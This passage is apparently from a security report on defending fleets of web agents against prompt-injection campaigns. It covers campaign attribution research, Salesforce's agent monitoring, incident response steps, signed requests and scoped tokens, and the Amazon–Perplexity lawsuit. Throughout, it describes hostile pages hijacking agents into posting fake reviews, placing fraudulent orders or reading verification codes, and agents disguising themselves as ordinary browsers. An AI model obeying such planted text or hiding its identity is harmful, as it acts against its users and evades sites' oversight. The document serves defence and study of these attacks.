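An attacker who spreads a campaign over 40 differently worded pages removes the most useful link between the sessions. *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a machine-learning workshop paper, studied whether a provider could still identify which sessions came from the same attacker.

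The main dataset has 2,000 synthetic sessions. Of these, 70% are harmless, 15% are isolated attacks, and 15% belong to campaigns that span several sessions. Language models wrote the attacks from invented attacker profiles, each with its own writing style, preferred tools and timing.

The method measures three things about each session: the order in which the agent used its tools and met errors, the timing of those steps, and the letter patterns in the prompt. It then compares two sessions:

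similarity = 0.6 × similarity of tool use + 0.4 × similarity of writing style

The researchers used calibration data to choose the weights, and timing received a weight of zero. Timing was also weak by itself in the main tests, so a provider shouldn't assume that campaigns will show up as bursts of activity.

The method achieved an AUC of 0.82, meaning that it scores a pair of sessions from the same campaign above an unrelated pair 82% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%. Existing detectors that score one session at a time reached at most 52% when the researchers compared their scores, and language models that read the sessions in batches reached 51%. A simpler combination of tool use and writing style, without tuned weights, did about as well as the full method, so the exact formula matters less than those two signals.

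Some of the 82% came from recognising a type of attack or a way of writing. The figure fell to 60% when Park and colleagues compared only attacks with the same kind of payload, and also when they gave each attacker two writing styles and shared each style among many attackers. Simple disguises of tool use, timing and wording together reduced the original 82% only to 81%, but they did not test an attacker who could see the similarity scores and adapt to them.

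Even 82% is too low for automatic blocking. Two thousand sessions form almost two million pairs, so a threshold that wrongly linked 1% of unrelated pairs would create about 20,000 false links. The researchers recommend filtering the sessions first, then using the scores to choose which groups an analyst should review.

In small tests on two working agent frameworks, the figure was between 66% and 71%, still under controlled conditions. Hijacked web agents would be even less like the test conditions, because thousands of honest users write the prompts and their writing styles reveal nothing about the attacker. The provider would have to compare the hostile pages instead. The method seems better suited to agents run by an attacker, where one person or program may write the requests for hundreds of accounts.

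### Salesforce's alerts for users, agents and organisations

Salesforce, a business software company, monitors agents that its customers build on its Agentforce platform. Two of its security staff described the system at a conference in March 2026. According to *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts* (2026), a summary based on a transcript of their talk, the system compares each session with the past behaviour of the user, the agent and the organisation. Combining the three comparisons reduces false alarms, since an action that is unusual for one user may be routine for the agent.

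The platform received about 1.8 million prompts a day from 55,000 organisations, and the system produced fewer than 30 alerts a day for staff to investigate. That is a manageable workload, but the alert count doesn't measure how many attacks the system missed.

Salesforce's system uses records of what the agents did, including how many database calls they made, how much of the data they accessed, and how rarely agents access those fields. It does not read the prompts for this purpose, because they are customers' data. *When AI Agents Go Rogue* (Huang, 2026) describes a proof of concept that grouped agents by more than 30 such measures. Huang, one of the talk's two speakers, also lists gaps in the logs among the main difficulties. According to the summary of the talk, Salesforce's early logs recorded actions without showing which user or agent had caused them. Marlow would need logs that identify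 both to trace a review back to the page behind it.

This is the only one of the three systems that has monitored live customers, but it monitors business databases, and web agents behave less predictably. Salesforce's *Forensic Behavioral Analysis* notes that anomaly detection works best when behaviour is consistent. An agent that updates sales records does much the same thing every day, whereas a Marlow agent might buy a kettle one day and book a train the next. A single review is also normal for most users and agents, so Marlow would have to add baselines for each source page and each destination.

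The system's alerts arrived 12 to 24 hours after the activity, and new agents caused extra false alarms for about their first 14 days. Salesforce planned to score sessions while they were running and, after further testing, to end the most extreme ones automatically.

### What a fast stop is worth

In Marlow's loss estimate, 5,000 agents read a hostile comment. The attack succeeds against 80% of them, and 60% of the hijacked agents complete the harm, so the comment harms 2,400 accounts. If the agents read it at an even pace over ten hours, 250 will have read it after 30 minutes. If Marlow stops the campaign then, the total is 250 × 80% × 60% = 120 harmed accounts, and each further minute of delay adds four more.

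Defenders have to notice, confirm and stop the campaign within those 30 minutes. The first 50 agents read the comment within six minutes, so a running count for each page could raise an alert with more than 20 minutes left. A system with Salesforce's delay would raise an alert only after the ten hours were over.

The agents may also read the comment at an uneven pace. If half of them read it in its first hour, while it was near the top of a forum, 1,250 would have read it after 30 minutes, and the same response would leave 600 accounts harmed. In that case, Marlow would gain more from an automatic temporary block than from a faster investigation.

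### The order of the response

A provider should begin with whatever is still increasing the harm and leave repairs until the campaign has stopped.

1. Block the source. Marlow should save a copy as evidence, then stop all its agents from loading the page. If the same text appears elsewhere, the block has to cover those copies as well. If the source is an outside component, Marlow has to disable it or return to an earlier version.

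2. Halt the affected action type. Blocking the page does nothing about agents that have already read it, so Marlow should also stop agents from posting reviews, at least for that seller. Salesforce gives its customers policies of this kind, which can block exports of sensitive data.

3. Revoke sessions. This applies to every agent that read the source, including those that have not visibly misbehaved. Deleting a cookie from Marlow's own browser isn't enough if the attacker has copied it, because the website may still accept the copy. Marlow has to get the website to end the session, by logging out properly or asking the site to do it. Mailboxes should come first. Salesforce has announced an assistant that will be able to freeze users who behave atypically.

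4. Clear stored memory. Marlow should remove notes that agents saved after reading the source, including later notes derived from them. If Marlow can't trace those notes, it may have to restore each agent's memory from before the first exposure, which would also delete harmless notes.

5. Notify users and websites. Users need to know which account the agent used, what it did and whether to change a password. The shop needs a list of the false reviews, and the site that hosts the hostile text needs its exact location. If the attacker has stolen bank details, Marlow should warn the users immediately, while the earlier steps are still under way.

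6. Reverse what can be reversed. The shop can delete reviews and cancel orders that it hasn't shipped. Marlow shouldn't send the same agents back to the hostile page to do this, since they could be hijacked again. If the attacker has stolen data, users can still replace a bank card or change a password.

The harm from a false alarm depends mainly on the second step. If Marlow's agents normally post 500 reviews a day, halting reviews for two hours delays about 42 of them. If they send 200,000 emails a day, halting email for two hours delays almost 17,000, some of which may be urgent. Marlow can therefore halt reviews on fairly weak evidence, but should require stronger evidence before it stops all email.

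Frequent false alarms would make even halts that cause little disruption a nuisance. In the cross-session benchmark, the memory-limited reader wrongly flagged three of the 14 harmless cases that resembled attacks. At the same rate, if Marlow's fleet produced 1,000 similar cases a day, it would get about 214 false alarms a day.

### Caps, staged releases and separate groups

A fleet-wide cap limits how often all of a provider's agents combined can take an action, rather than how often each agent can. Marlow might let its agents post 50 reviews of any one seller per day and require staff approval for more. The campaign could then post at most 50 reviews on the first day without approval, even if Marlow had not recognised it as an attack.

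A cap can also stop honest users. If 5,000 of them want concert tickets when a sale opens, a cap of 500 orders per seller would shut out 4,500. Someone could also use up a rival's allowance of reviews to keep genuine customers from posting theirs. Caps should therefore be tight for actions that are rarely urgent, such as reviews and votes, and looser for purchases. An attacker can still post 50 reviews for each of 40 sellers, though this would promote any one seller less than if all the reviews were for that seller.

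In a staged release, a provider gives a new model, prompt or component to a small share of users before everyone else. If Marlow began with 1%, a faulty or compromised update would initially reach 10,000 people. A staged release works best for faults that appear in ordinary use. It is less reliable against an attacker, who could wait until the update had reached everyone. It would also delay a security fix, because the other 99% of users would still have the old weakness during the trial. For an urgent fix, Marlow might shorten the trial and accept a greater risk of breaking something else.

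Marlow could also divide its users into ten groups of 100,000, each with its own session storage, shared memory and administrator passwords. Someone who broke into one group's storage would not automatically get access to the other nine, and Marlow could shut down one group while the rest continued to work. But if all ten groups used the same model, one hostile page could still hijack agents in every group. Using different models might reduce that risk, though Marlow would then have to test and maintain several versions of the product.

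A provider that monitors each group separately can miss a campaign spread across several of them. If twenty unusual reviews are spread evenly over ten groups, each group shows only two. Marlow should therefore add up the counts from all the groups, even if it keeps the underlying records separate.

### The privacy cost of comparing sessions

When a provider compares what thousands of users' agents read, its record of shared pages might reveal who had read about a medical condition or looked for a divorce lawyer. Park and colleagues warn that their measurements of writing style can also encode a person's or team's habits. They recommend restricting access to the data, keeping it only for a short time, and comparing sessions from separate customers only under explicit rules.

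Marlow can detect the review campaign without the full text of users' requests. For each action, it could record the time, the type, the destination, hashes of the outside text the agent had read, and whether the user had asked for the action. Hashing gives only limited protection, because someone with access to the records could hash a list of known pages and look for matches. A website warned about a false review doesn't need the user's request or browsing history to remove it.

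Marlow could delete these records after a week, but then it might be unable to trace an instruction that had stayed in an agent's memory for a month. It could also hide each source from its analysts until at least 20 users' agents had read it and then acted unusually. That would keep most users' browsing private, but it would also hide a campaign against 15 people.

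## What websites can check when agents sign in

When 2,000 of Marlow's agents post reviews that nobody requested, the reviews come from the accounts of 2,000 of the shop's customers. Each agent acts through a session that a real user opened, perhaps in a browser the shop already recognises. The shop's login check can miss the campaign even when it works correctly, because it identifies whose account is in use but not who is directing the actions.

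Websites also have trouble telling which visitors are agents. A legitimate agent may look like an ordinary browser, and a criminal's bot may identify itself as a well-known agent. Every browser identifies itself with a short text called the user agent string, which anyone who writes a bot can change.

### Bots that claim to be agents, and agents that look like people

Help Net Security's *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* reports that Cequence, which sells bot detection, found both kinds of disguise in its customers' traffic in autumn 2026. In one October week, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits from a credential stuffing operation using the name of a popular consumer agent. Every visit went to the sign-in page and returned an error. The operation made about one and a half times as many visits as all the genuine agents that Cequence counted across five industries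 that week.

In the second case, a large telecom carrier began to receive a new kind of automated traffic in September, one day after a big consumer platform released its own personal agent. The traffic grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000 within three weeks. The agents signed in, completed multi-factor authentication, checked bills and put phones in shopping carts while presenting themselves as an ordinary desktop browser.

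A browser update made the automated traffic easy to distinguish from the carrier's human customers. The customers took about two weeks to adopt the new version, but its share of the automated traffic rose from almost none to about 98% in 48 hours, as it would if one company had updated all its hosted browsers together. Cequence scored more than 270,000 of the transactions as automated but not malicious, and the carrier let the traffic continue under monitoring. That score is Cequence's own judgement, and a hijacked agent that did only ordinary things might have received the same score.

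At a third company, a global consumer brand, Cequence's analysis of visitors' behaviour blocked 3.51 million unauthorised login attempts in 31 days. About 82% of that traffic, or 2.9 million attempts if the percentage counts attempts, scored too low to trigger conventional bot detection. Cequence has a commercial interest in this comparison, and the published figures omit the attacks its method missed and the honest customers it blocked. The figures are still good evidence that a login with a low bot score can be unauthorised.

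In a separate sample of 281,627 agent visits in mid-October, agents only read pages or compared products in 85% of visits. In about one in seven, they went on to book, buy, sign in or manage an account. A site can therefore leave most agents alone and check them only at the steps where an impostor or a hijacked agent could do damage.

| Check | Against a bot that claims to be a known agent | Against a hijacked agent in a customer's session |
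|---|---|---|
| Signed requests | Exposes the bot, if the real provider signs all its traffic | No protection, since the signature is valid |
| Limited access tokens | The bot needs a token, which a stolen password alone should not provide | Confines the agent to the permitted actions and amounts |
| Fresh proof from the user | Can stop a payment even after a stolen password works | Stops the action if the user notices and refuses |
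| Limits per provider | Works only if the site can tell the bot from the real agent | Caps the total across many accounts |

### Signed requests

Web Bot Auth is a proposed way for an agent's provider to prove that a request is its own. It uses a pair of digital keys, one private and one public. The private key produces signatures, and the public key can verify them but cannot produce them. According to the explainer *Web Bot Auth*, the process has three main steps:

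1. The provider creates the keys and publishes the public one at a standard web address.
2. The agent's software signs selected parts of each request with the private key and attaches the signature.
3. The website, or a network company that handles its traffic, fetches the public key and checks the signature.

The marketplace could have used signatures to reject the fake agent, provided the genuine one signed everything it sent. Otherwise, a missing signature would not show that an agent was fake. Signatures would not have helped the carrier learn about its undeclared visitors, because an agent that passes for an ordinary browser can leave the signature out.

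The protocol is not yet a standard. Meunier and Major (2026), who work at Cloudflare and Google, set it out in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. They published the working group's first version, numbered 00, on September 1, and it expires in March 2027 unless they renew it. According to the blog post *web-bot-auth*, the group had been due to submit its specifications for approval by April 30, 2026.

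According to the same post, early adopters included OpenAI, which signed its Operator agent's requests; Google, which was experimenting with signatures; and Cloudflare, Amazon's web firewall and the hosting company Vercel, which could verify them. Operator no longer exists, so the post doesn't show whether OpenAI's current agents sign their requests.

Signing is simplest when the agent runs in a hosted browser, because the private key can stay on the provider's machines. If a provider put the same key in every copy of a browser extension, the key would be on millions of computers, and an attacker who extracted it could sign requests as that provider. The provider could give each copy its own key instead, but would have many more keys to manage and revoke.

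A valid signature also doesn't show that the agent is still following its user's instructions. The software signs whatever request the agent makes, so a review prompted by a hostile page has the same valid Marlow signature as one the user asked for. An attacker who opens a Marlow account and runs an agent through it also gets valid signatures. The signatures do give the shop a reliable way to group the 2,000 reviews and a company to contact about them, which could help Marlow block the source sooner.

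### Tokens that permit only named actions

A logged-in session usually allows everything the account owner can do. A website can instead give the agent an access token, a code that permits only certain actions. For a kettle purchase, the shop might issue a token that lets Marlow's agent search the catalogue and, within the next hour, place one order of up to €40 for delivery to the user's saved address.

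The shop enforces these limits on its own servers, so they hold even if the agent is hijacked and Marlow's controls fail. An attempt to post a review or change the password would fail because the token doesn't cover those actions. An attacker who stole the token could try to use it until it expired, but would not have access to the whole account.

The user has to approve the token's limits somewhere the agent can't click. Otherwise a hijacked agent could request a token with wider powers and approve it itself. The shop also has to apply the limits to its own software. A token that restricted only the checkout button would leave open the route that Zenity found through Amazon's shopping assistant.

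A token doesn't prevent misuse within its limits. The 10,000 orders of a €12 item in Marlow's threat model would all pass under a €40 limit. The shop could name the seller or the exact product in the token, but the user often wants the agent to make that choice.

Tokens also require work from the website. An agent that clicks through ordinary pages normally uses the browser's cookie, so a shop would have to recognise the agent's session and restrict it, or build a separate interface for agents. A large shop might do this, but a small one may lack the staff and have too few customers who use agents to justify the work.

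### Fresh proof from the user

Cequence advises sites to reserve extra verification for payments, changes of payee and changes to who controls the account. A hijack can happen long after login, so a second factor provided in the morning doesn't show that the user wants a payment the agent makes in the afternoon.

Many sites ask for fresh proof of identity by emailing a code, but this proves only that whoever is acting can read the inbox. An agent with access to the mailbox, as Comet had in Brave's demonstration, can read the code and enter it or pass it to an attacker. Codes sent by text message have the same weakness if the user's messages also appear in a browser tab the agent can read. The carrier's agents also completed multi-factor authentication, but Help Net Security does not report whether their users typed the codes or the agents retrieved them.

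Better proof requires something outside the agent's reach, such as a fingerprint or a confirmation on a separate phone. The site should display the exact action there, such as "Pay €310 to a new payee", and accept the confirmation only for that amount and payee. With a general confirmation, a hijacked agent could wait for the user to approve a genuine payment and then change the details. Even a specific confirmation proves only that the user approved the payment, and the offer behind it may still be fraudulent.

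### Limits for each provider

Websites commonly limit how often one account can do something. A limit of one review a day would not have stopped the campaign against Marlow, because each of the 2,000 accounts posted only one. Limiting login attempts per account also does little against credential stuffing, where attackers may try each account once.

A shop that can identify Marlow's agents could add a combined limit on their reviews. If they normally post about 100 reviews of a seller in a given period, the shop might publish the first 200 and hold the rest until someone has checked them. The attacker's 2,000 reviews would then have a tenth of their intended effect, or less if some of the first 200 were genuine. The shop can also notice a listing that hijacks agents from several providers, which Marlow can't do from its own records.

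If these limits are tight and apply only to agents that identify themselves, providers have a reason not to identify their agents. A site could offset this by giving signed agents fewer CAPTCHA tests and treating unsigned automated traffic more strictly. But a provider gains little from this if the site uses the signature to block its agents altogether, which is the central problem in Amazon's dispute with Perplexity.

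### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet's assistant, which can shop in a customer's Amazon account. The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* explains that the assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site.

Amazon complained that Perplexity's assistant entered password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent and in violation of Amazon's terms, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* reports Amazon's claim that the two companies had agreed in 2024 to pause agentic shopping, and that Perplexity later resumed it by disguising the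 agent as an ordinary Chrome browser. Amazon also argued that the agent created security risks.

Perplexity answered that people have a right to choose which AI they use. In a statement in The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, it accused Amazon of protecting its advertising income, since AI agents "don't have eyeballs" for adverts.

The main legal question was whose permission counts under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a US federal law against hacking that prohibits access to a computer without authorisation. In 2016, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled in a case between Facebook and a company called Power Ventures that a site could revoke an outside company's access even if users had shared their passwords with that company. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes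 that no court had applied this rule to AI agents before Amazon's case.

In March 2026, a district judge temporarily barred Comet's agent from Amazon. She found strong evidence that the agent entered users' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's, as MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon* reports.

The Ninth Circuit lifted the ban on August 4. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, explains that the judges treated the assistant as a tool. On the facts before them, the user, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon's computers. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary people to criminal liability for using an agent. But they limited the ruling to the meaning of "access" and left Amazon free to regulate its customers' access through its terms of service.

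Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but on September 10 the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Later that month Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied more on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). Eslinger (2026) reported in *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* that at a hearing on November 20, the district judge indicated that at least one claim, about what Perplexity's own employees had done, might be viable.

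In *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, Eslinger (2026) reported on December 1 that the judge's latest ruling removed some of Amazon's claims but allowed those about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed. The ruling doesn't decide whether Amazon is right about the remaining claims.

None of these rulings requires agents to identify themselves or websites to admit them. The law firm Pearl Cohen concludes that anti-hacking law may be of limited use against agents that run on the user's own device at the user's direction, and expects contract terms to become the main ground for disputes. How the law applies to hosted agents is less certain, because their provider's machines connect to the website directly.

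Amazon can also block agents without going to court. On September 20 it began blocking Meta's Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. Amazon argues that agents should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part, and it compares them to food delivery apps that need a restaurant's consent. It objects that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta said at Muse's launch that the agent can use login details from secure storage without seeing them. That protects the password from a hostile page, but wouldn't stop a hijacked agent from acting once logged in.

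At least on security grounds, Amazon's argument for making agents identify themselves is stronger than its argument for refusing them. A shop that knows which visitors are agents can count their actions and warn their provider about an attack campaign. Refusing every agent would prevent attacks through agents the shop can recognise, but it would also push users towards agents that hide what they are. Amazon also has a commercial reason to refuse agents, since it complains that they bypass the personalisation on its shopping pages.

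### Objections on competition, small developers and privacy

A website that sells through its own assistant could use security as a reason to block a rival's assistant. Judge Milan Smith warned in the August ruling that a ban would reduce consumer choice and hold back a new technology without good reason, MediaPost reports. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), Mozilla and the AI research group EleutherAI were among the organisations that supported Perplexity's appeal. Civil liberties groups urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the law, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*.

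In comments published with McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, says site operators need the power to keep out hostile traffic, but he expects them to claim more power than they need. He also says that if every site could set binding terms for how people browse, users might unknowingly break the law during everyday tasks.

Small developers face a more practical obstacle, because anyone can create keys and sign requests but each website decides which signers to trust. If most shops accepted only five large providers, they could turn away a two-person company's agent even though its signature was valid. Someone who runs an open-source agent at home may have no provider to vouch for it. Reid and colleagues list agent identity standards among the missing infrastructure that other controls depend on.

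A shop could let agents from unknown signers read pages and compare prices, but require fresh proof from the user before a purchase. Small developers' agents could then still make the 85% of visits that carry the least risk, though their customers would be interrupted more often than a trusted provider's customers.

Users have more privacy if all of Marlow's agents share one key, because the key reveals only that a customer uses Marlow. The shop can still tell customers apart by their accounts. If each user had a permanent key instead, websites could compare their records and recognise the same person across all of them.

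A provider may hold far more of this information than any website. CNA's *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature* reports that two Comet users sued Perplexity in November 2026, alleging that it collected the addresses of sites they visited even though they had switched that collection off, and that both had used Comet to research medical conditions. The court has not yet tested these claims. If providers had to share browsing records with websites to prove that their agents were honest, this kind of information would reach many more companies.

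### Who pays when a hijacked agent acts

Suppose 10,000 hijacked Marlow agents each order a €12 item from a fraudulent seller, who takes the €120,000 and disappears. The sessions are valid, and each user has authorised their agent to shop. The users, their banks, the shop or Marlow could bear the loss.

The Ninth Circuit's reasoning treats the user as the person who accesses the site, but it offers only limited guidance on who is responsible for the agent's orders. The court expressly left open whether a provider could be liable on other grounds, including tort law, which covers negligence. The case also did not involve a hijacked agent. A user who asks for a kettle and gets an attacker's product has a much stronger argument that the purchase was not theirs than a user whose agent did what they asked.

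Each party has a plausible argument against paying. Marlow can say that its users chose to connect their accounts, and the users can say that they had no way to prevent the hijack. The shop can say that the orders came from valid sessions, but it also approved the seller and could have asked for fresh proof. If the shop's terms prohibit unauthorised agents, it might argue that the users broke them, although that would not show that the users wanted the item. The users' banks may ask whether the users authorised the payments, which might be unclear under older rules for stolen cards and passwords.

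No user is likely to sue over €12, so without an agreement in advance, users may bear much of the loss. Marlow could promise in its terms to refund purchases made by a hijacked agent, and agree with large shops on how to divide the cost. This would also give Marlow a financial reason to reduce correlated failure, since it would have to pay for all 10,000 orders at once.

The website's checks would affect such a dispute as well as the attack. A signature could show that an order came through Marlow, and a token could show what the user had permitted. A fingerprint confirmation would make it harder for users to deny approving the order, even if a hostile page had misled both them and their agent. To show that the page had misled them, Marlow would need its own record of what the agent had read, but users may not notice a €12 charge until weeks after Marlow has deleted that record.
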